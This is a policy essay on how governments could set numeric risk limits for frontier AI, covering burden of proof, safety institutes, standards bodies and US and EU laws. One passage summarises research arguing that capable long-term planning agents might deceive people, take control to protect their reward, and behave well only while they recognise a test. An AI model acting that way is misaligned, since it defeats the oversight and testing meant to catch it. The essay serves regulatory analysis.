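Independent teams would probably catch the developer's favourable assumptions. Suppose the government hires a team and shares its intelligence on attackers, but the team has to rely on the developer's data about safeguards. The team would estimate the added risk at 1.32 in 10,000, so the release would fail. Correcting only the number of attempts would give 1.08 in 10,000, which would still block it. Independent estimates are therefore most useful when a developer has made small adjustments to get just below the limit. They are less reliable if the developer chooses and pays the teams, since a team that wants more work has a reason to please its client.

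The regulator could also give each step to a different assessor, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. If all the assessors were impartial and had the facts, they would arrive at 1.65 in 10,000, and the release would fail.

However, people who each see only one step can miss how the steps affect one another. If the system made attacks so much easier that ten groups tried each year instead of six, the added risk would be 3.15 in 10,000, almost twice the assessors' total. Somebody has to review the whole chain, and that should be the regulator rather than the developer.

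Another remedy is to compare the upper end of the estimated range with the limit. If the developer's figure could be ten times too low, the regulator would treat 0.9 in 10,000 as 9 in 10,000 and block the release. On the developer's own figures, its safeguards would have to remove about 98% of the added risk before the system could pass. If better evidence narrowed the possible error to threefold, 93% would be enough, which would give developers a reason to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty. But they would also have a reason to report a narrower range than the evidence supports. The regulator should therefore set the width of the range itself, preferably based on the size of the errors in earlier estimates, although it would have few such results for rare catastrophes.

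Exceeding a limit could instead trigger notice to the regulator or a review. Because a review burdens a developer much less than a ban, the government could set the trigger far lower, for example at 0.1 in 10,000. The developer's estimate of 0.9 would then lead to a review. To avoid one, the developer would have to report about a sixteenth of the impartial figure, whereas understating it by 40% would be enough to get below the original limit. The experts in the OECD survey favoured more scrutiny of systems above a risk threshold but were divided on an automatic ban.

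The reviewers would still have to decide whether to allow the release. They might conclude that the risk is probably above 1 in 10,000 but could easily be below it. The developer could go ahead anyway unless the reviewers had the power to refuse, in which case the law would need to specify what happens when they cannot reach a confident conclusion.

### Who has to prove it

Suppose the reviewers accept the estimate of 1.65 in 10,000 but think it could be up to ten times too high or too low, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 16.5 in 10,000. As in the earlier example of a legal ceiling, the release then fails if the developer carries the burden of proof and goes ahead if the state carries it. Any legal limit within that range would give the same two results.

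When nobody can measure the risk well enough, the effect of a numeric limit depends on who bears the burden of proof. The limit works as a ban if developers have to prove they meet it, but rarely constrains them if the state has to prove they exceed it. A government that sets a number without assigning the burden of proof leaves that more important decision to whoever applies the law.

If a risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the burden of proof matters only when the estimate lies between a tenth of the limit and ten times the limit. Whichever side bore the burden, a model that knows almost nothing about biology would pass a limit on biological attacks, and a model whose estimated risk is a hundred times the limit would fail. Better evidence would narrow the range in which the burden matters. For extinction, though, nobody can say how wrong the estimates might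 be, so the burden of proof would decide the outcome for almost any model capable enough to make extinction a concern.

Some researchers would openly accept a ban for one class of system. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Stuart Russell and colleagues consider agents that plan over long periods much more effectively than people. If developers trained a sufficiently capable agent of this kind to maximise a reward that people could later withhold, it would have a reason to deceive people or take control to protect that reward. Cohen and colleagues expect tests to miss this tendency, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it had a real opportunity. They would therefore prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

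The proposed ban on capable long-term planning agents needs no estimate of the probability of disaster, and it is much narrower than a ban on all frontier AI. It would not cover the system in the worked example unless that system were also a long-term planning agent. The regulator would instead have to define how long a plan must be and how capable an agent must be before the ban applies, without relying on tests that the agent might recognise. Computing power could serve as a crude proxy. The ban would also cover any safe agents that met the definition, which is easier to justify for a possible loss of human control than for damage society could repair.

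For harms that society could recover from, a government could divide the burden of proof. The government would first have to show through tests that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards withstand a specified attack, such as a thousand hours of attempts by a skilled team with full access to the public product. As with the American rule on radiation doses, each side would have to prove something it can examine. The government would use the probability limit to decide where to set the capability threshold and how demanding the attack should be.

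Officials could still specify the wrong attack in a test. According to Downer, the safety assessments for the Fukushima nuclear plant relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and whether its backup generators would fail independently. An AI model could pass a demanding test and then help an attacker who used a method the officials had not considered. The regulator would need the power to change the test and reopen an approval when someone found such a method, but it could do little about a model whose weights the developer had already published.

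## What safety institutes and standards bodies could do

Regulating through concrete tests creates five jobs for public bodies: deciding how much risk is acceptable, building risk models, turning the acceptable level into tests, checking that developers pass them, and revising the tests as AI models improve. The first is mainly about values and the others are mainly technical, so different bodies could do them.

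The jobs also have to happen in the right order. OpenAI has proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and making it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments that OpenAI's plan reads like a list of obligations "but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The same is true of thresholds, because someone has to choose a limit before an institute can derive a pass mark from it.

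### What the institutes can do now

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's technology department. According to its *About* page, its purpose is to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe". It has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its findings reach companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But ministers set it up without legislation, so it has to negotiate access to models and cannot stop a release. In May 2026 it announced that it would work with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and share methods with its Australian counterpart. This work would help with risk models and tests, but not with choosing an acceptable level of risk.

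CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so it can measure how much a model could help an attacker who bypassed the safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies.

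CAISI could therefore combine knowledge of models with knowledge of attackers, as a good risk model requires, but it has little money for this. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year including computing (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 25 people, $20 million for 50 and $100 million for 250. They would need to test models from at least five companies, each for several kinds of danger.

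The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a general-purpose model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Its weakness is access to threat information, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states and the Office depends on what their intelligence services choose to share.

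The institutes also have an international network, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024. It could make its members' tests comparable, so two countries with the same limit would be more likely to reach the same conclusion about a model. It has no power over companies and cannot set a limit for its members.

### The workshop at the Paris summit

The UK institute and the OECD held a workshop on thresholds at the AI Action Summit in February 2025. People from the nuclear and aviation industries met experts from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI, Humane Intelligence and the EU AI Office. The organisers' summary lists no legislators as participants.

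According to the summary, some participants had doubts about copying the precise probabilities that nuclear and aviation regulators use. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they pointed to AI systems' lack of accident history and many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing its thresholds.

The history of nuclear power supports this reply. Britain's first large nuclear power station opened in 1956, and by 1967 the safety expert F. R. Farmer had proposed a limit line that required larger radioactive releases to be rarer. Regulators can therefore start discussing a number without decades of accident data. But nuclear engineers could estimate risk from the failure rates of parts, which is not possible for a neural network. The reply is a good argument for starting the discussion early, but a weaker one for expecting estimates of AI risk to become as useful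 as those for reactors.

Participants also found it hard to translate a risk threshold into a capability threshold, and noted that different approaches to risk modelling had led to different ways of setting thresholds. They warned against applying the same standard of evidence to both cybercrime, which is well established, and autonomous AI, which is new. Some worried that a precise probability would hide the value judgements behind it.

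The organisers left three groups of questions open:

- how to measure each type of threshold without encouraging companies to game it
- how to bring AI experts and other experts together and build consensus
- what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

There was no separate question about who should choose the acceptable level. The organisers invited further research, but almost a year later, in January 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found no authoritative set of thresholds. The UK institute's agreements with Microsoft and Australia address parts of the first question.

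### What the standards leave to the user

Many companies already manage risk by following published standards, so a standards body could in principle set a numeric threshold. Schuett and colleagues say thresholds are central to both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk. Both let the user choose the level. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on a general standard under which each organisation decides how much risk it may take, given its own objectives. ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard that companies can be certified against, requires criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. Each company writes its own criteria, so two developers could both be certified even if one accepted a thousand times as much risk as the other.

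In Europe, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires providers of these systems to reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but gives no figure. Once the Commission has formally endorsed a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so a risk tolerance written into the standard would have legal effect. But these standards do not cover general-purpose models, for which the code of practice is the main guide.

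Standards committees would be much better at deciding how developers should calculate and report risk than at deciding how much risk the public should bear. For example, a standard could specify whether to use the average or the median of several expert estimates, which baseline to subtract and what period to cover. Developers currently make these choices for themselves. Committees would be a poor choice to set the acceptable level of risk because they work by consensus, much of their expertise comes from industry, and voters cannot remove their members.

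Anderson-Samways and colleagues would give standards bodies more power. They want a government or industry body to standardise the thresholds, companies to alert the authorities when a model reaches one, and outside auditors to verify individual test results.

### A classified threshold

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several US agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the capability threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and NIST's director has a consulting role in the process. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

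This is a capability threshold with mild consequences, and the order does not specify the level of risk it should correspond to. The threshold is also secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework for working with developers by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

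Some secrecy is justified, as the worked example shows. Its risk limit was 1 in 10,000 per year, and its capability threshold was a rise of 2 in 100,000 in each attempt's chance of success. Anyone who knew both figures could divide one by the other and learn that the government expected five attempts a year:

1/10,000 ÷ 2/100,000 = 5

Officials who want to protect that estimate can publish the risk limit or the exact capability threshold, but not both. They should publish the risk limit, because that is the figure the public has a right to an opinion on. Legislators with security clearance could check that the secret threshold matches the published limit.

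The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors would probably catch technical errors, but they would depend on the Defense Department for funding, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

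### Two proposals in Congress

In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a larger role for NIST. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide suggested that people with national security expertise should test whether models help with weapons, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework is not yet a bill, and how it would be enforced is undecided.

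A June draft from Rep. Obernolte's office would have formally established CAISI to receive accident reports and license private verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give both jobs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Developers would identify their own risk thresholds, and the largest would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

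The bill defines an acceptable level of risk only in words. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This test could be very permissive. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so a disaster that killed 1,000 people would cost $10 billion. A model expected to bring $1 billion of benefits a year would pass as long as the yearly chance of that disaster was below 10%, which is 1,000 times the loosest industrial limit. A verifier could give extra weight to mass deaths, but the definition does not require it. The definition also does not require developers to keep reducing the risk once the benefits outweigh it, as the ALARP duty would.

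Congress would thus leave much of the decision about acceptable risk to private verifiers, whom the developers hire. To protect their independence, the bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and let the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could work for many years before anyone had clear evidence against it.

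The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The suspension would last 45 days at first and could then be extended for renewable periods of 90 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The government would therefore have the burden of proof for these emergency orders, so a very uncertain risk estimate would favour the developer.

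| Task | IAPS proposal (2024) | Executive order (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Cantwell's framework (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide the acceptable level | Government or industry body | Nobody | Congress in words, verifiers in practice | Not stated |
| Build risk models | Companies | Nobody | Developers | Not stated |
| Turn the level into tests | Companies | NSA and other agencies, for hacking only | Developers and verifiers | NIST |
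| Check compliance | Outside auditors | NSA director | Verifiers and auditors | Government, outside testers and auditors |
| Revise | Not stated | NSA and other agencies | Under Secretary, who reviews the rules every year | NIST |

### Recommending and deciding

A safety institute has the expertise to estimate risks but no mandate to decide what risks the public must bear. A legislature has that mandate and can make up for its limited expertise by asking for advice, whereas an institute cannot give itself democratic authority. This favours having an institute recommend thresholds and an elected body set them.

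A bill in the U.S. Senate would follow this order for AI oversight as a whole. A cabinet secretary would run a testing programme and, within 360 days of enactment, send Congress a detailed recommendation on standards, certification and licensing. The recommendation could include an acceptable level of risk. But Congress would not have to act on it, and a year is a short time to build a testing programme and learn from it.

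Britain has a more complete version of this procedure for greenhouse gases. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, an expert committee recommends a limit on emissions for each five-year period. Ministers must propose a limit by a fixed date, both Houses of Parliament vote on it, and ministers who depart from the committee's advice must publish their reasons. A similar law for AI would make it hard for a government to quietly ignore its institute or delay the decision. It would work less well than the climate law in one respect, because officials can check emissions against the limit every year but could not check AI risk as reliably.

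If an institute recommends a single number, legislators may approve it because they cannot judge the alternatives. The institute could instead show them what several limits would require. The table does this for the invented system, which without safeguards adds 4.5 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. It assumes that blocking a given share of attackers' requests for help removes the same share of the added risk.

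| Limit on added yearly risk | Share of requests that safeguards must block | Realistic attack tests without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78% | 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | About 130 |
| 1 in a million | 99.8% | About 1,350 |

If the institute estimated the cost and delay of each limit, a legislator could choose among them without knowing how to build a risk model. The institute's estimates would still influence the choice, so it should publish its assumptions where security allows and ask outsiders to check them.

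An institute may also have reasons to recommend a loose limit. The British and American institutes rely on developers' cooperation, and a company that disliked a strict recommendation could give them less access to its next model. CAISI, the American institute, is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, so maintaining good relations is part of its job. A legal right to examine models, like the one the EU has, would let institutes give honest advice with less risk of losing access.

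Legislators should not have to vote on every revision. New models appear every few months, and a test can become useless once developers train for it or attackers find a new method. The institute or a regulator could change the tests on its own authority, as long as they still checked models against the limit the legislature had chosen. The AI Act offers a compromise for larger changes. The Commission can amend the Act's compute threshold, but the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. This is faster than passing a new law, though an inattentive legislature may let a bad change through.

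Officials should also be able to revise thresholds in both directions. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the amount of computation above which a model falls under the law, but not lower it. If better algorithms made models below the threshold dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law before the rules could cover them.

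## Which numbers governments have already adopted

California, New York and Illinois all define an AI catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. None has set a maximum probability for such an event. The European Union has not set a number for either severity or probability. It lets developers decide what risk is acceptable, under the European Commission's supervision.

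| Law | Severity figure | Words in place of a probability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer, though the Attorney General can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | The same | The same | The same |
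| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | The same | The same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | None | "Acceptable" | The developer, though the Commission can intervene |

### What the American figure covers

California's definition covers only harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). A model that helped with 20 separate attacks, each killing 40 people, would not meet the definition, even though it contributed to 800 deaths. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

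The definition mainly determines which dangers a large developer has to cover in its published safety framework. The developer chooses the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose such a danger. The state can fine the developer for breaking its own framework, but the law does not forbid releasing a model, however high the risk.

SB 53 also leaves "material" undefined. Suppose one developer takes it to mean a yearly chance above 1 in 100, and another a chance above 1 in 100,000. The hypothetical system in the earlier worked example adds 0.9 in 10,000 with its safeguards, so only the second developer would call its risk material. If the Attorney General thought the first developer had misled the public, he would have to sue, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. When experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, many statements about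 risk could meet that standard.

Illinois copied this approach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Developers again choose the thresholds, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a technology supplier, describes the new yearly audit as a check that a developer follows its own framework. An auditor could therefore approve a developer whose thresholds were far too loose, as long as the developer had followed them.

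### The prohibition New York removed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 came closer to setting a risk threshold. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

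The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced this version with California's definition, which lowered the death toll that counts as a catastrophe, and removed the rule against taking an unreasonable risk of one. Legislators also removed a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). That requirement tested whether a developer was responsible for a harm and did not limit how much risk it could take.

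The word "unreasonable" could have brought a probability into court without the legislature choosing one. In negligence cases, American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, under which leaving out a precaution is unreasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. At American agencies' value of $10 million per life, an attack that killed 1,000 people would cost $10 billion. With an added yearly probability of 0.9 in 10,000, the expected loss is $900,000 a year. A developer would have acted unreasonably if it left out a safeguard that would remove this risk for less than that. The judge would still need an estimate of the probability, and the answer would change tenfold if the estimate did.

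### How developers set their own criteria in Europe

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but its definition of "systemic risk" gives no figure for either. A risk from the most capable general-purpose models is systemic if it has a "significant impact" on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must assess and reduce this risk, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to do so.

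Developers that sign the Code commit to specifying their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They then decide whether to go ahead with a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. For weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. Developers must leave a safety margin for error and explain why their criteria keep the risk acceptable.

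The Code separately requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk. They can do this in words, for example by rating a disaster "unlikely" and its impact "high". So a developer can follow the whole Code without giving a numeric probability.

The Commission's AI Office receives each developer's framework and a report on each model, including the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Developers do not need the Office's approval before releasing a model. If officials think a developer's criteria for acceptable risk are too loose, they can compare them with other developers' criteria, because *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least "the state of the art". This comparison would show whether a developer was less careful than its rivals, but not whether all of them accepted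 too much risk.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models date from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas California can impose at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission therefore needs evidence of danger, and if the developer challenged the order, judges would have no figure in the Act to compare that evidence with.

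### The two federal bills

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, uses the same figures as the states, but to limit when the government could block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

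"Imminent" describes how soon a harm may happen, not how likely it is. Suppose a model adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That risk is 100 times the loosest limit in other industries, but the chance of an attack on any given day is about 1 in 36,500. The department might have no suspect, target or date to show the court, and a judge could decide that the risk was enormous but not imminent.

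Safety advocates reacted angrily. The journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it much harder to block a model than under the main bill before Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that other critics complained the draft would let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". Anthropic later promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws.

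Criticism of the death threshold in Anthropic's draft is partly unfair, because Anthropic took the figure from California law. But California uses the figure to determine which dangers a company has to write about, while the draft would use it to determine when the federal government may stop a model. Officials therefore could not use this power against a model that was about to help kill 40 people.

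The main bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July with five original co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It too allows emergency orders only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. The model with the 1% yearly chance would probably qualify on the day of its release.

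The FRONTIER Act would also let the government act faster, because the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders without first getting a court's approval. Once an order was final, a judge could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act contains no numeric probability, but it would let officials introduce one without a vote in Congress. If the Secretary had published methods for judging imminent catastrophic risk, officials would have to apply them before issuing a final order, and those methods could include a numeric limit.

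Supporters of stricter rules have not asked Congress for a numeric risk threshold either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Senate leaders to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, but they did not propose an acceptable level of risk in their letter.

### The Paris Call and the UN

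International agreements are even less specific. At Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, sets no common risk limits. Its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised, without deadlines, to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

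Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The countries at Seoul were far fewer and had a narrower task, and they still agreed on no thresholds, so a worldwide numeric limit by November 2027 is unlikely. A common definition of a catastrophe might be more realistic, since three American states already share one.

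### Why legislators quantify severity and not probability

Severity is easier to define and check than probability. After a disaster, officials can count the dead, but they cannot tell whether the chance beforehand was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. But legislators do not seem to have chosen the severity figures by any precise method. At $10 million a life, $1 billion in damage is equivalent to 100 deaths, so New York's original figures roughly matched each other. Its current figures, which it took from California, do not. Legislators could have chosen a probability just as roughly. The British criterion for industrial accidents pairs 50 deaths with a limit of one in 5,000 per year, and the American laws already include roughly the same death toll but no probability limit. Ease of definition also does not explain why the EU set neither number. A death toll would be a poor measure of some harms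 the AI Act covers, such as damage to fundamental rights.

Governments have probably avoided stating a permitted probability partly because they would be attacked for it. Critics attacked Anthropic for a figure that was already law in California. A legislature that allowed a one in 5,000 chance per year of killing 50 people would face the same accusation, with more justification, because it would be openly permitting the risk. But legislators could have avoided much of the blame by leaving the number to an agency. California requires its technology department to recommend updates to the law every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The independent experts who wrote the EU's Code also set no probability, even though they did not have to face voters.

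The lack of an accepted estimate better explains the Code's approach. The Code requires developers to estimate probabilities but lets them use words, which suggests that its drafters thought likelihood mattered but did not trust the available numbers. California's legislators also described reporting as a way to give the government and the public better information. Still, experts who cannot agree whether a risk is above one in 5,000 will often disagree about whether it is "material" or "unreasonable". Officials and judges applying these words still need an estimate, but they can reach a decision without stating the probability they relied on.

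A simpler explanation for the three state laws is that they require disclosure and do not forbid any release, so they do not need a permitted probability. Developers can tell from a severity figure alone which dangers to report on.

A government that can stop a model needs some test of how likely harm is. The texts that grant this power use words such as "imminent" or "acceptable" rather than numbers, probably mainly because there is no reliable estimate of the risk. American nuclear regulators have much better estimates and have published numeric goals despite any political drawbacks, but even they do not make those goals licence conditions.
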